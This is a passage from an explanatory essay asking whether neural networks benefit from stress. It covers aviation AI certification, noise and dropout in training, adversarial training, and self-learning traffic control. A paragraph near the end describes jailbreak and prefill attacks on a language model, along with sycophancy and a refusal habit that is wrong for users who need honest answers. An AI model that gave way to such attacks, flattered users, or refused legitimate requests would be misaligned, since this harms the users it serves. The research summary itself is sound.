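Engineers could train a new version on the ground, repeat the old tests, add tests for the conditions that caused trouble, and submit the results for approval. Every aircraft would then receive the same version, which would stay frozen until the next one. A more ambitious scheme would have the regulator approve this procedure in advance, with limits on what may change, so that small updates wouldn't need a complete new certification.

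Knowing whether a repair has worked is difficult because retraining on hazy images can also change the network's answers to clear ones. Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers need to establish the full scope of a failure, which is hard when its cause lies inside a trained model. Approved updating is therefore most convincing when engineers can retest the whole system on the ground. It is much less convincing when a network updates itself in flight, because the new version might not be tested until another aircraft is approaching.

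### Aviation rules and the EU AI Act

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period ended in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not issued its responses in September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

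According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the first proposal leaves out systems that learn in operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It might cover a frozen detector that only advises the pilot. EASA is developing its guidance faster than its regulations. The latest draft of its concept paper, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", which may run with little or no human involvement in real time.

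Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on machine learning in aviation since 2019. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A supplement on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

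The EU AI Act is more permissive about continued learning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows their makers to achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans. Delseny and colleagues would call such measures resilience. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck interpret the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demands for resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify legal shortcomings in both.

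For systems that keep learning in service, the European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a detector misclassified distant aircraft as birds, stored the images under the label "bird" and learned from them. Each flight would reinforce the error. The article requires protection against such feedback loops but doesn't forbid learning in service.

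In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in many regulated products.

For aircraft, the AI Act instead obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes certain aviation rules. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, extended that duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation and left the existing aviation authorities in charge. Article 15 will therefore apply to the detector mainly through aviation rules, which EASA has so far only proposed.

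## Neural networks trained with random noise

The frozen detector in the aircraft would have been trained using random numbers at almost every step. Probably the most common reason for calling deep learning antifragile is that this noise disturbs the training and the network turns out better for it. Delseny and colleagues doubted the claim but gave little explanation. The claim depends on whether the noise helps and whether the gain belongs to the finished network or to the process that produced it.

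### Three ways to add randomness

Most training programs use some form of stochastic gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. To compute it exactly, the program would have to run every training example through the network before each small adjustment of the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent takes less computation per adjustment because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, using a new batch each time.

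Suppose a dataset has only four photographs, whose gradients for one parameter are 4, 2, 1 and −3. The exact gradient is their average, 1, so the program should lower the parameter slightly. A batch of the first two photographs gives 3, so the program lowers it three times as far. A batch of the last two gives −1, so the program raises it instead. These errors, called gradient noise, average out to zero and shrink as the batches get larger.

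Dropout adds noise inside the network. A network consists of many units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on a result. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. For each training example, switch off each unit at random, for instance with a probability of one half.
2. Run the example through the remaining units and adjust their parameters.
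3. Switch all the units back on, and draw again for the next example.
4. After training, leave every unit on and scale the parameters down, so that the signals have about the same average size as before.

Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Without it, units can learn to correct one another's mistakes in ways that work only for the training examples. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations.

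The third method is to add noise to the inputs. Each time the program uses a photograph, it adds a new random number to each pixel and leaves the correct answer unchanged. The network never gets the same photograph twice, so fitting each one precisely is harder.

### What small input noise does to the loss

Input noise is the easiest of the three to analyse. Let L(x) be the loss on an input x, and let ξ be the noise, with a separate random value ξᵢ for each pixel. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion gives

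L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now average over the noise. If each ξᵢ is zero on average, the middle term disappears. If the values are also independent and have the same variance σ², only the terms with i = j survive from the last sum, which leaves

average of L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

This is the approximation for H from the porcelain-cup section, with many pixels instead of one level of stress. Lower loss is better, so the signs are reversed. A positive sum means noise raises the average loss, so the network is fragile to noise. An antifragile network would need a negative sum.

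One might expect training with noise to produce exactly that, since a negative sum would lower the noisy loss even further. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explains why it doesn't. Take a network with one output y, a right answer t and a squared-error loss, L = ½(y − t)². Then

∂²L/∂xᵢ² = (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

The first part is the square of a slope, so it can't be negative. The second part can be. If the output is too high for some photograph and curves downward there, noise brings it closer to the right answer on average. But the best-fitting network gives the average of the right answers for each input, so its errors above and below cancel. To this order of approximation, the second part therefore vanishes at the minimum of the loss, and the cost of noise becomes

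(σ²/2) Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

averaged over the inputs. Training with noise amounts to minimising the ordinary loss plus this penalty on steep slopes. Suppose a network answers correctly at one input, but its output changes by 4 for each unit of change in that input. If the noise has a variance of 0.01, it adds 0.005 × 16 = 0.08 to the loss. If training flattens the slope to 1, the noise adds only 0.005.

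The penalty on the slope can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the output doesn't depend on the input. A detector like that would be useless, so some penalty remains. Training therefore moves the network from fragile towards robust, but no further. The Jensen gap starts out negative and rises towards zero.

The result assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the best fit. Noise could still help a real network on particular photographs, by chance turning a wrong answer into a right one. The expansion fails under strong noise, and accuracy may level out near a floor, as Classifier P's did.

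Bishop also shows that engineers can get the same network without noise, as long as the noise would have been small. They can add the penalty to the loss directly, or train normally and then calculate a correction to the parameters. This weakens the analogy with living things, because the network can get the benefit without being exposed to the stressor. But the benefit of training with noise is still real, just as exercise would still strengthen muscles if a pill did the same.

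### Moderate doses help when data are scarce

Srivastava and colleagues measured how different dropout rates affected errors on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The error was roughly flat with 20% to 60% of the units switched off during training, and it rose on either side of that range. At 90%, the network got 2.7% of the digits wrong. Part of the increase came from having too few active units. When the researchers enlarged the network to keep the number of active units the same across dropout rates, the error at 90% fell to 1.7%.

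Dropout's benefit also depended on the amount of training data. With only 100 or 500 digits, it didn't help, because the network could overfit despite the noise. The gain grew with more digits and then declined as overfitting became less of a problem.

Language models show a similar pattern when their developers run short of text. These models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a small model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount for its size, and repeated them many times. In some runs they replaced a share of the input tokens with random ones, while the model still had to predict the original text. They then tested every version on clean, unseen text:

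| Tokens replaced in training | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on unseen text | 4.015 | 3.912 | 3.841 | 3.865 |
| Passes through the data to reach it | 16 | 20 | 28 | 44 |

A loss of 4.015 corresponds to choosing among about 55 equally likely tokens, and 3.841 to choosing among about 47. This improvement is useful, and an intermediate amount of noise worked best among those tested. The model trained with 15% replacement also averaged 42.5% on five tests of reasoning and common sense, compared with 41.0% for the model trained without noise, although such scores are unreliable for a model this small.

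These results resemble hormesis. Varying the dose around its best level makes the outcome worse, as it did for the poisoned plant. If half the models trained with no replaced tokens and half with 30%, their average loss would be 3.940, compared with 3.841 if all of them trained with 15%.

The kind of noise matters too. Replacing 15% of the tokens with a visible "mask" helped less than random replacement, giving a loss of 3.910. Chen and colleagues suggest that a random token is harder to deal with because nothing marks it as wrong.

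The best dose also fell when they made training harder in other ways. They had the model predict half of the texts backwards, and sometimes predict a token further ahead instead of the next one. With both changes, the lowest loss was 3.841 with no tokens replaced, 3.805 with 5% replaced, and 3.879 with 15% replaced, which had been the best dose without the other changes. Thayer and colleagues had a similar worry about combined exposure to several chemicals.

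The experiment shows that a moderate dose of noise improves performance on ordinary text, which is closer to direct stimulation. It does not show the overshooting kind of hormesis, because the researchers switched the noise off for the final test instead of increasing it.

### Fresh data can make the best dose zero

For years, developers of large language models had enough text to use most of it only once, and they gradually gave up dropout. In 2012 a typical dropout rate was 50%. The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 10%, and the developers of LLaMA reported none. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this choice in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* by training models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on a single pass through the data. The models without dropout were better at predicting text, recognising grammatical sentences and answering questions.

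The largest model was trained with dropout rates of 0%, 15% and 30%, with three runs at each rate. It performed worse at 15% than without dropout, and worse still at 30%. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training also made the models worse. No low rate of dropout helped in these experiments, because a model that is trained on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit.

Text is running short again, and developers commonly repeat some of it. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much they repeated the text while keeping total training the same. A model might train on anything from 1.6 billion different tokens once to 50 million tokens 32 times. They compared ordinary dense models with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token.

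The smallest dense models could train on the same data about eight times with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four repetitions, and by 32 they performed worse than the dense models. High dropout rates hurt both kinds of model when the data was repeated only a few times but helped greatly when it was repeated many times. With enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models could beat dense models even at 64 repetitions.

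Jha and colleagues also added noise to the component that chooses which experts handle a token, but even the largest amount had no clear effect, so randomness by itself wasn't enough to help. Dropout probably worked because it made the model less dependent on any single expert. When they removed one expert at a time from the finished models, the loss rose less in those trained with dropout.

No amount of dropout, and no other method tested, fully matched training on the same total amount of fresh text. The noise undid part of the damage from repetition, but it didn't make the models better than they would have been with enough fresh text. A dose of noise still helps when the only option is to repeat text. But this is weak evidence that deep learning benefits from disorder in general, because an engineer with enough fresh text would do better without dropout.

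### Whether training needs gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent has a dose as well. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives its approximate size as

noise scale ≈ learning rate × number of training examples / batch size

where the learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. With 50,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 give a noise scale of about 39, and batches of 256 about half that. If the other settings stay the same, accuracy on new examples peaks at an intermediate batch size.

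A larger batch also leaves time for fewer steps, so a fair test has to hold the number of steps constant. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports such a test with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the learning rate tuned for each batch size, accuracy after 9,725 steps was 94.9% with batches of 2,048 and 92.5% with batches of 16,384, although the classifier with larger batches had processed eight times as many photographs. This is good evidence that gradient noise helped that classifier.

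But engineers can replace it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a similar classifier on CIFAR-10 using the gradient of all 50,000 photographs at every step. At first it did far worse than with stochastic gradient descent, and they then closed the gap in stages:

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
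| All photographs at every step, similar settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with a limit on the size of large steps | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Much of the original gap arose because the classifier had taken too few steps and its training was unstable, not because noise was missing. The penalty in the last row discourages large gradients on small groups of photographs. Earlier mathematical work had shown that stochastic gradient descent has approximately the same effect. An explicit penalty could therefore replace the noise, as in Bishop's analysis of input noise.

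Adding simple random noise back to the full gradient didn't close the gap. One kind of noise raised accuracy from 75.42% to 79.25%, while another lowered it to 61.41%. Even for one network and one set of photographs, whether noise helped training depended on the kind of noise.

In the runs in the table, the program still flipped and cropped the photographs at random, so Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness too. Without flips or crops, their method reached 89.17%, compared with 90.07% for carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent. They then trained on ten altered copies of the dataset, made in advance and kept fixed. Their method reached 95.11%, and stochastic gradient descent reached 95.20%.

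This refutes the claim that image classifiers need randomness in training to do well, at least on CIFAR-10. It doesn't show that the noise is useless in practice. Each step through the whole dataset takes a great deal of computation, and the researchers don't recommend training this way. Small random batches are still a practical way for an engineer with limited computing power to get a good network.

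It is less clear that gradient noise helps language models. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million parameters using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, tuning the other settings each time. The smallest batches gave the best results for the same amount of computation. The researchers attribute this mainly to efficiency, since small batches allow more steps with the same computation and language-model training usually stops well before the parameters settle.

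They also reran an earlier experiment in which very small and very large batches had both done badly, which had suggested that a middle dose was best. The pattern came from incomplete tuning. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, keeps a running average of past gradients, and once they made that average change more slowly, small batches became competitive. A dose-response curve can therefore have a peak simply because the other settings suit the middle doses.

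### The training process and the finished network

If we treat the training process as the system, there is evidence that it benefits from a dose of noise under some conditions. The stressor might be dropout or replaced tokens, and the test is whether the network performs better on new data than one trained on the same data without the noise. The worst outcome is usually tolerable, because engineers can discard a bad run before anyone relies on the result. However, Srivastava and colleagues found that training with dropout typically took two to three times as long.

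Noise doesn't make the training process better at training networks, because each run starts from new random parameters and keeps nothing from the last. One could say that a single network, followed from its first training step into service, benefits from exposure to noise, since it later does better than an otherwise identical network trained without it. But the network stops gaining from noise when training ends.

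A frozen network is at best robust to the noise it trained with. Srivastava and colleagues trained a network with dropout and left the noise on afterward. They ran the same digit through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and averaged the answers. It took about 50 runs to match the ordinary network with all its units on. With more runs the average was slightly better than the ordinary network, but the difference was well within the margin of error, so the noise that had helped in training gave the finished network no measurable gain.

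In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (2023), Pravin, Martino and colleagues use "antifragile" in a different sense for trained networks. They set groups of parameters to zero and test the network on clean and deliberately harmful inputs. They call the parameters fragile if performance falls, robust if it stays the same, and antifragile if it rises.

Some networks improved when they lost parameters, so damage can benefit a finished network if it removes something harmful. The label is confusing, though, because the "antifragile" parameters are the ones whose removal improves the network. Making the cut permanent also creates a new network, which won't necessarily gain from another cut. When Pravin and colleagues then retrained only the robust and antifragile parameters, several networks became more accurate on the harmful inputs, but retraining meant the networks were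 no longer frozen.

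## Neural networks trained on attacks

Random noise is a fairly mild stressor, because most of it cancels out. An attacker can instead choose changes to an image that all push the network towards the same mistake. In adversarial training, engineers attack their own network this way as it learns and train it to give the right answer anyway. This greatly raises its accuracy under attack but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

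Simple arithmetic shows how different the two stressors are. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i. If no value may change by more than ε, an attacker who moves each one by ε in the harmful direction adds about

ε × Σᵢ |gᵢ|

to the loss. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixel values, each with a slope of 0.0001, and ε is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attack then adds 0.8 to the loss. If each value instead moves up or down by 8 at random, the loss typically changes by only about 0.025, and it is as likely to fall as to rise.

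### Find the worst change, then train on it

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an image, y is the right answer and r is the change to the image. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change within the limit that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the engineer looks for parameters that keep this worst loss low. A solution with almost no loss would make the network locally robust around nearly every training image.

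Nobody can try every possible change, so the training program searches for a bad one with a method called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Work out, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and move it a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now further than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
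4. Repeat a few times, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting image.

For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and ε is 8, the search might start at 103 and go to 105, 107 and then 108, because 109 would be over the limit.

The search could miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that similar searches won't find anything much worse.

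Their wide network for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of the photographs correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training with ε at 8, it classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Networks trained on large one-step attacks, which are weaker than multi-step ones, learned to handle the images from those attacks but did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to multi-step attacks. Network size also mattered, since some small networks trained on strong attacks gave the same answer to every image.

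### Results on a standard benchmark

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10, again with ε at 8:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Top of the leaderboard | 93.68 | 73.71 |

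The top network, from 2024, trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times as many as are in CIFAR-10's training set. The problem is much harder with 100 classes, where RobustBench's best network gets 75.22% of unaltered photographs right and 42.66% under attack. Perfect scores may not be possible. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people.

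The scores are upper limits, because a better attack can lower them. One network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that took account of its defence. The scores of two other networks fell from 71.28% to 64.20% and from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Training on attacks greatly improves a network's accuracy under attack. This makes the finished network more robust, but it still doesn't gain from being attacked, since even the best one on the leaderboard loses 20 points.

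### The cost on ordinary images

The bill comes in accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 at several attack strengths:

| Attack strength (ε) | None | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | 92.20 | 89.64 | 86.54 | 79.57 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | | 69.92 | 57.79 | 41.93 |
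| Ordinary network under the same attack (%) | | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Training on attacks made the network less accurate on unaltered photographs at every attack strength tested. Mixing unaltered photographs into each training batch recovered some of that accuracy but reduced robustness by a similar amount. At an attack strength of 8, the network trained on the mixture scored 84.72% on unaltered photographs and 37.56% under attack.

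Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for some kinds of data. In one such case, objects belong to two classes and have one strong clue that points to the right class 95% of the time, plus many weak clues, each only slightly better than a guess. A classifier that averages the weak clues can be more than 99% accurate. But an attacker who can shift every clue slightly can make all the weak ones point to the wrong class, though not reverse the strong one.

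They showed that if a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary cases, its accuracy under this attack is at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

where p is the reliability of the strong clue. With p at 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary cases gets at most 19% right under attack. One that uses only the strong clue gets 95% both times. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the data itself.

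The theorem doesn't establish that photographs have this structure. People recognise objects despite tiny changes in brightness, which suggests that robust clues exist, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks. Whatever the cause, robust networks have measurably lower accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were less accurate on these images by 7.6 points in the main CIFAR-10 test, 17.5 with 100 classes and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. About half of the matches were only approximate.

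The best networks have a smaller gap. The leaderboard's top network is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary one on unaltered photographs, but it is larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images that the ordinary network didn't have. To measure the accuracy lost to the attacks alone, researchers would have to train an identical network on the same images without attacking it.

In a few cases, training on attacks also seemed to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues found this when training examples were scarce, mainly with handwritten digits. With the full set of digits, training on weak attacks raised accuracy from 99.31% to 99.41%, a difference of ten digits out of 10,000 that could easily be chance. In Bunzel's comparison, only two networks trained on attacks did better than their counterparts trained without them, by about 0.4 points each.

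### Attacks that improve ordinary accuracy

The AdvProp method produced more convincing gains. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that training on attacks lowers accuracy because of batch normalisation. This common component re-centres and rescales the signals inside a network, using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Suppose a signal averages 2 on unaltered photographs and 6 on attacked ones. In an evenly mixed batch the average is 4, so the component centres neither kind properly.

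AdvProp uses one set of normalisation components for clean images and another for attacked images, and shares the other parameters between them. Engineers discard the set for attacked images after training, so the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one.

The researchers trained a family of networks called EfficientNets on ImageNet and measured accuracy on unaltered photographs. B0 is the smallest network here and B7 the largest:

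| Attack strength in training (ε) | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 (%) | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| B3 (%) | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| B7 (%) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

B0's results look like hormesis, with a small gain at the lowest dose and a small loss at the highest. For B7 the best dose was higher, and accuracy reached 85.3% at a strength of 6, the strongest attack in the experiment. B7's useful range is therefore at least 1 to 6, but the results don't show where it ends. Stronger attacks also used more search steps, so "dose" here combines attack strength and the number of steps. The peaks for B0 and B3 depend on differences of a few tenths of a point and could partly be due to chance. The gain for B7 is easier to believe because it appears at every strength.

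Separate normalisation matters most for networks that perform poorly when trained on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images. ResNet-152, an older design, had an accuracy of 79.0% after ordinary training. Plain training on the mixture lowered this by 2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8. For B7, plain mixed training with attacks of strength 4 already gave 85.1%, and separate normalisation added only 0.1 points. At strength 6, the accuracy from plain mixed training fell to 85.0%.

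AdvProp also helped with kinds of difficult images that the training attacks did not include. B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on a set of unusually hard natural photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images whose textures researchers had replaced. Its error score on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images fell from 59.4 to 52.9. These gains are much larger than the gain on ordinary photographs, and suggest that the network learned something more general than how to resist one attack. But Xie and colleagues didn't report accuracy under attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks also became better at resisting attacks.

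This counts as a benefit from exposure if the control is a network of the same design trained on the same photographs without attacks. The result is less favourable if the control also gets the same amount of computation. With a five-step attack, each batch needs about seven passes through the network instead of one: five to build the attack, one to learn from it and one to learn from the unaltered images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes a test that limited AdvProp to the computation of an ordinary training run, which allowed only 15 rounds through the data. Accuracy dropped to 66.8%. The paper then proposes ways to produce the attacked images with less computation, aiming to keep the benefit.

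AdvProp offers a real gain from stress when an engineer has a fixed set of photographs and plenty of computing power, but the original method could do more harm than good when computing power is limited.

### What makes a parameter "antifragile"

Pravin and colleagues trained four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, using only unaltered images. To decide which parameters were "antifragile", they then stressed the trained networks externally, with a one-step attack strong enough to halve each network's accuracy, and internally, by removing parameters.

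The researchers removed parameters with three filters, applied either to one layer or to the whole network. One started with the lowest values and worked upward, another started with the highest and worked downward, and the third removed only the values in a narrow band that moved across the whole range. After each of 25 steps, the researchers measured accuracy on unaltered and attacked images.

The labels depend on the baseline. Pravin and colleagues assume that accuracy should fall in proportion to the share of parameters removed, so a network that has lost 40% of a layer should keep 60% of its original accuracy. They add up the differences from this baseline over all the steps and call the parameters "robust" if the total is near zero, "fragile" if it is negative and "antifragile" if it is positive. If the network keeps 80% of its accuracy instead of 60%, that step counts towards "antifragile",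 even though the damage made the network less accurate.

This is a long way from Taleb's definition, and in typical cases it is the reverse. Here are two invented layers, with accuracy as a percentage of the undamaged network's:

| Share of the layer removed | 0% | 50% | 100% | Label from Pravin and colleagues | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 50 | 0 | | 0 |
| Layer A | 100 | 90 | 10 | Antifragile | −35 |
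| Layer B | 100 | 20 | 10 | Fragile | +35 |

H is the detection rule from the porcelain-cup section, and it classifies layer A as fragile and layer B as antifragile. Because the baseline is a straight line, a curve that starts on it, stays well above it and ends close to it must bend downward overall, which is Taleb's sign of fragility. Like the cup, layer A tolerates moderate damage and then fails.

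Some layers didn't fail when the researchers removed all their parameters. Pravin and colleagues trace this to batch normalisation, which keeps averages from training and passes a usable signal on to the next layer. Such a layer gets a high "antifragile" score, but "dispensable" would describe it better. A network benefited from the stress only when its accuracy rose above its original level. The first and last layers were fragile in every network and on every dataset.

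A third score compares the two kinds of image by scaling each curve to its own starting point, then subtracting the curve for unaltered images from the curve for attacked ones. By this formula, a positive score means that the damaged network holds up relatively better under attack, but Pravin and colleagues interpret it the opposite way. This makes it hard to know which layers they mean by "fragile" when they use the score to guide training.

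When Pravin and colleagues retrained every layer of ResNet-18 except the fragile ones, the network kept more of its accuracy under attack than with ordinary training. It did so on all three datasets, with larger gains on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet than on MNIST. The paper shows these gains as curves, without exact figures.

The comparison with ordinary training is a sensible control, but the one-step attack is a weak test. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers retested more than 50 defended networks with AutoAttack, most were over 10 points less robust than claimed. Selective retraining may be useful, but its success wouldn't show that any parameter gains from stress.

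### Attacks that were not in the training

Real attackers can exceed the limit that engineers chose for training. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better against attacks weaker than the training attack. Above that strength, accuracy on handwritten digits soon dropped sharply, much as a building designed for an earthquake of one magnitude can fail in a stronger one. No training can help if an attacker may change each pixel by more than half of the full brightness range, because they can then turn any image plain grey.

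*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained on attacks of a single strength perform substantially worse against attacks of a different strength. The paper's alternative is one network trained on attacks of many strengths, with the expected strength as an extra input. This network lost less performance even when that input was wrong, which matters because defenders rarely know how strong the next attack will be.

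The kind of attack can change too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested this with 40 pretrained networks and six datasets. The researchers trained every network further on attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel. They then tested each one on the same kind of attack, attacks with two other kinds of limit, unaltered images, and images with everyday damage such as blur, snow and compression. How well the training carried over depended heavily on the network's design. Convolutional networks, an older type that scans an image in small patches, often did better than the more popular attention-based ones. The training objective also mattered. TRADES, which penalises a network for answering differently on the original and attacked versions of an image, did better overall than training on the attacked images alone.

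A network can do well on average over several attacks and still fail against one of them. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the networks did worse than random guessing. Other changes to an image exceed the pixel limits. A person can still recognise an object after its image's hue and saturation are shifted and its brightness is kept the same, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which such shifts cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

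*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma-3-27B-IT against one threat at a time and tested it on the others. The threats included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and prefill attacks (where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer). Training against one threat sometimes protected the model against another and sometimes made it more vulnerable. The paper's explanation is that training stabilises a particular behaviour, which helps against another threat only if that behaviour is also appropriate there. A habit of refusing, for example, could protect a model from both jailbreaks and prefill attacks, but would be the wrong response to a user who only needs an honest answer.

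## Traffic controllers and image classifiers that keep learning

Unlike a frozen model, a system that keeps learning after deployment could benefit from stress, because the stress may change how it responds later. Traffic engineers have built a controller of this kind and call it antifragile, at least relative to other controllers. But experiments with image classifiers show that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn if training continues long enough.

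### Holding cars back at the edge of a city centre

Up to a point, more cars in a city centre mean more completed trips. Beyond a critical number, the cars block one another, fewer trips finish, and the centre may become gridlocked. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The fragile nature of road transportation networks*, used this relationship to prove that road networks are fragile, meaning that their losses grow faster than the disruption.

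*Antifragility in complex dynamical systems* (Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues, 2024), a review of applications from traffic to cancer treatment, distinguishes a system's "intrinsic" response to stress from the response that a feedback controller can "induce". Its preprint, *Antifragility as a complex system’s response to perturbations, volatility, and time* (2023), argues that a good controller may help even an intrinsically fragile system. It also warns that how a system is classified can depend on the measure of performance.

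Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024), in *Antifragile perimeter control*, tried to build such a controller for city traffic. Perimeter control uses traffic lights around the centre to keep the number of cars inside below the critical number. They simulated a city with a centre and a surrounding region, using traffic curves based on measurements from Yokohama. Every three minutes, the controller sets the share of waiting traffic, from 10% to 90%, that may cross the border in each direction. Its small neural network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completed trips.

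The researchers started from an existing learning controller and made three changes:

- Rates of change: the existing controller receives the number of cars and an estimate of normal demand. The new one receives the number of cars, how fast that number is changing, whether the change is speeding up, and how many trips are finishing.
- Spare room: an extra reward encourages the controller to keep each region a little below its critical number, and penalises it for approaching that number too fast.
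- Damping: a penalty discourages sudden swings in the signals, which the information about rates of change would otherwise cause.

The controller learns to keep spare room in ordinary traffic, before any disruption happens, because its designers wrote that margin into the reward. The spare room resembles the extra strength that a muscle builds, but a muscle builds it after exercise.

Each run had 50 episodes of ordinary traffic followed by 25 with steadily growing disruption. In one version, extra traffic appeared in the centre, reaching 12,000 vehicles in the last episode, or about a third of normal demand. In the other, the centre lost up to 30% of its capacity, as it might after accidents or during road works. The researchers tested the controllers on each new level of disruption before training them on it, so every test was harder than any the learning controllers had trained on.

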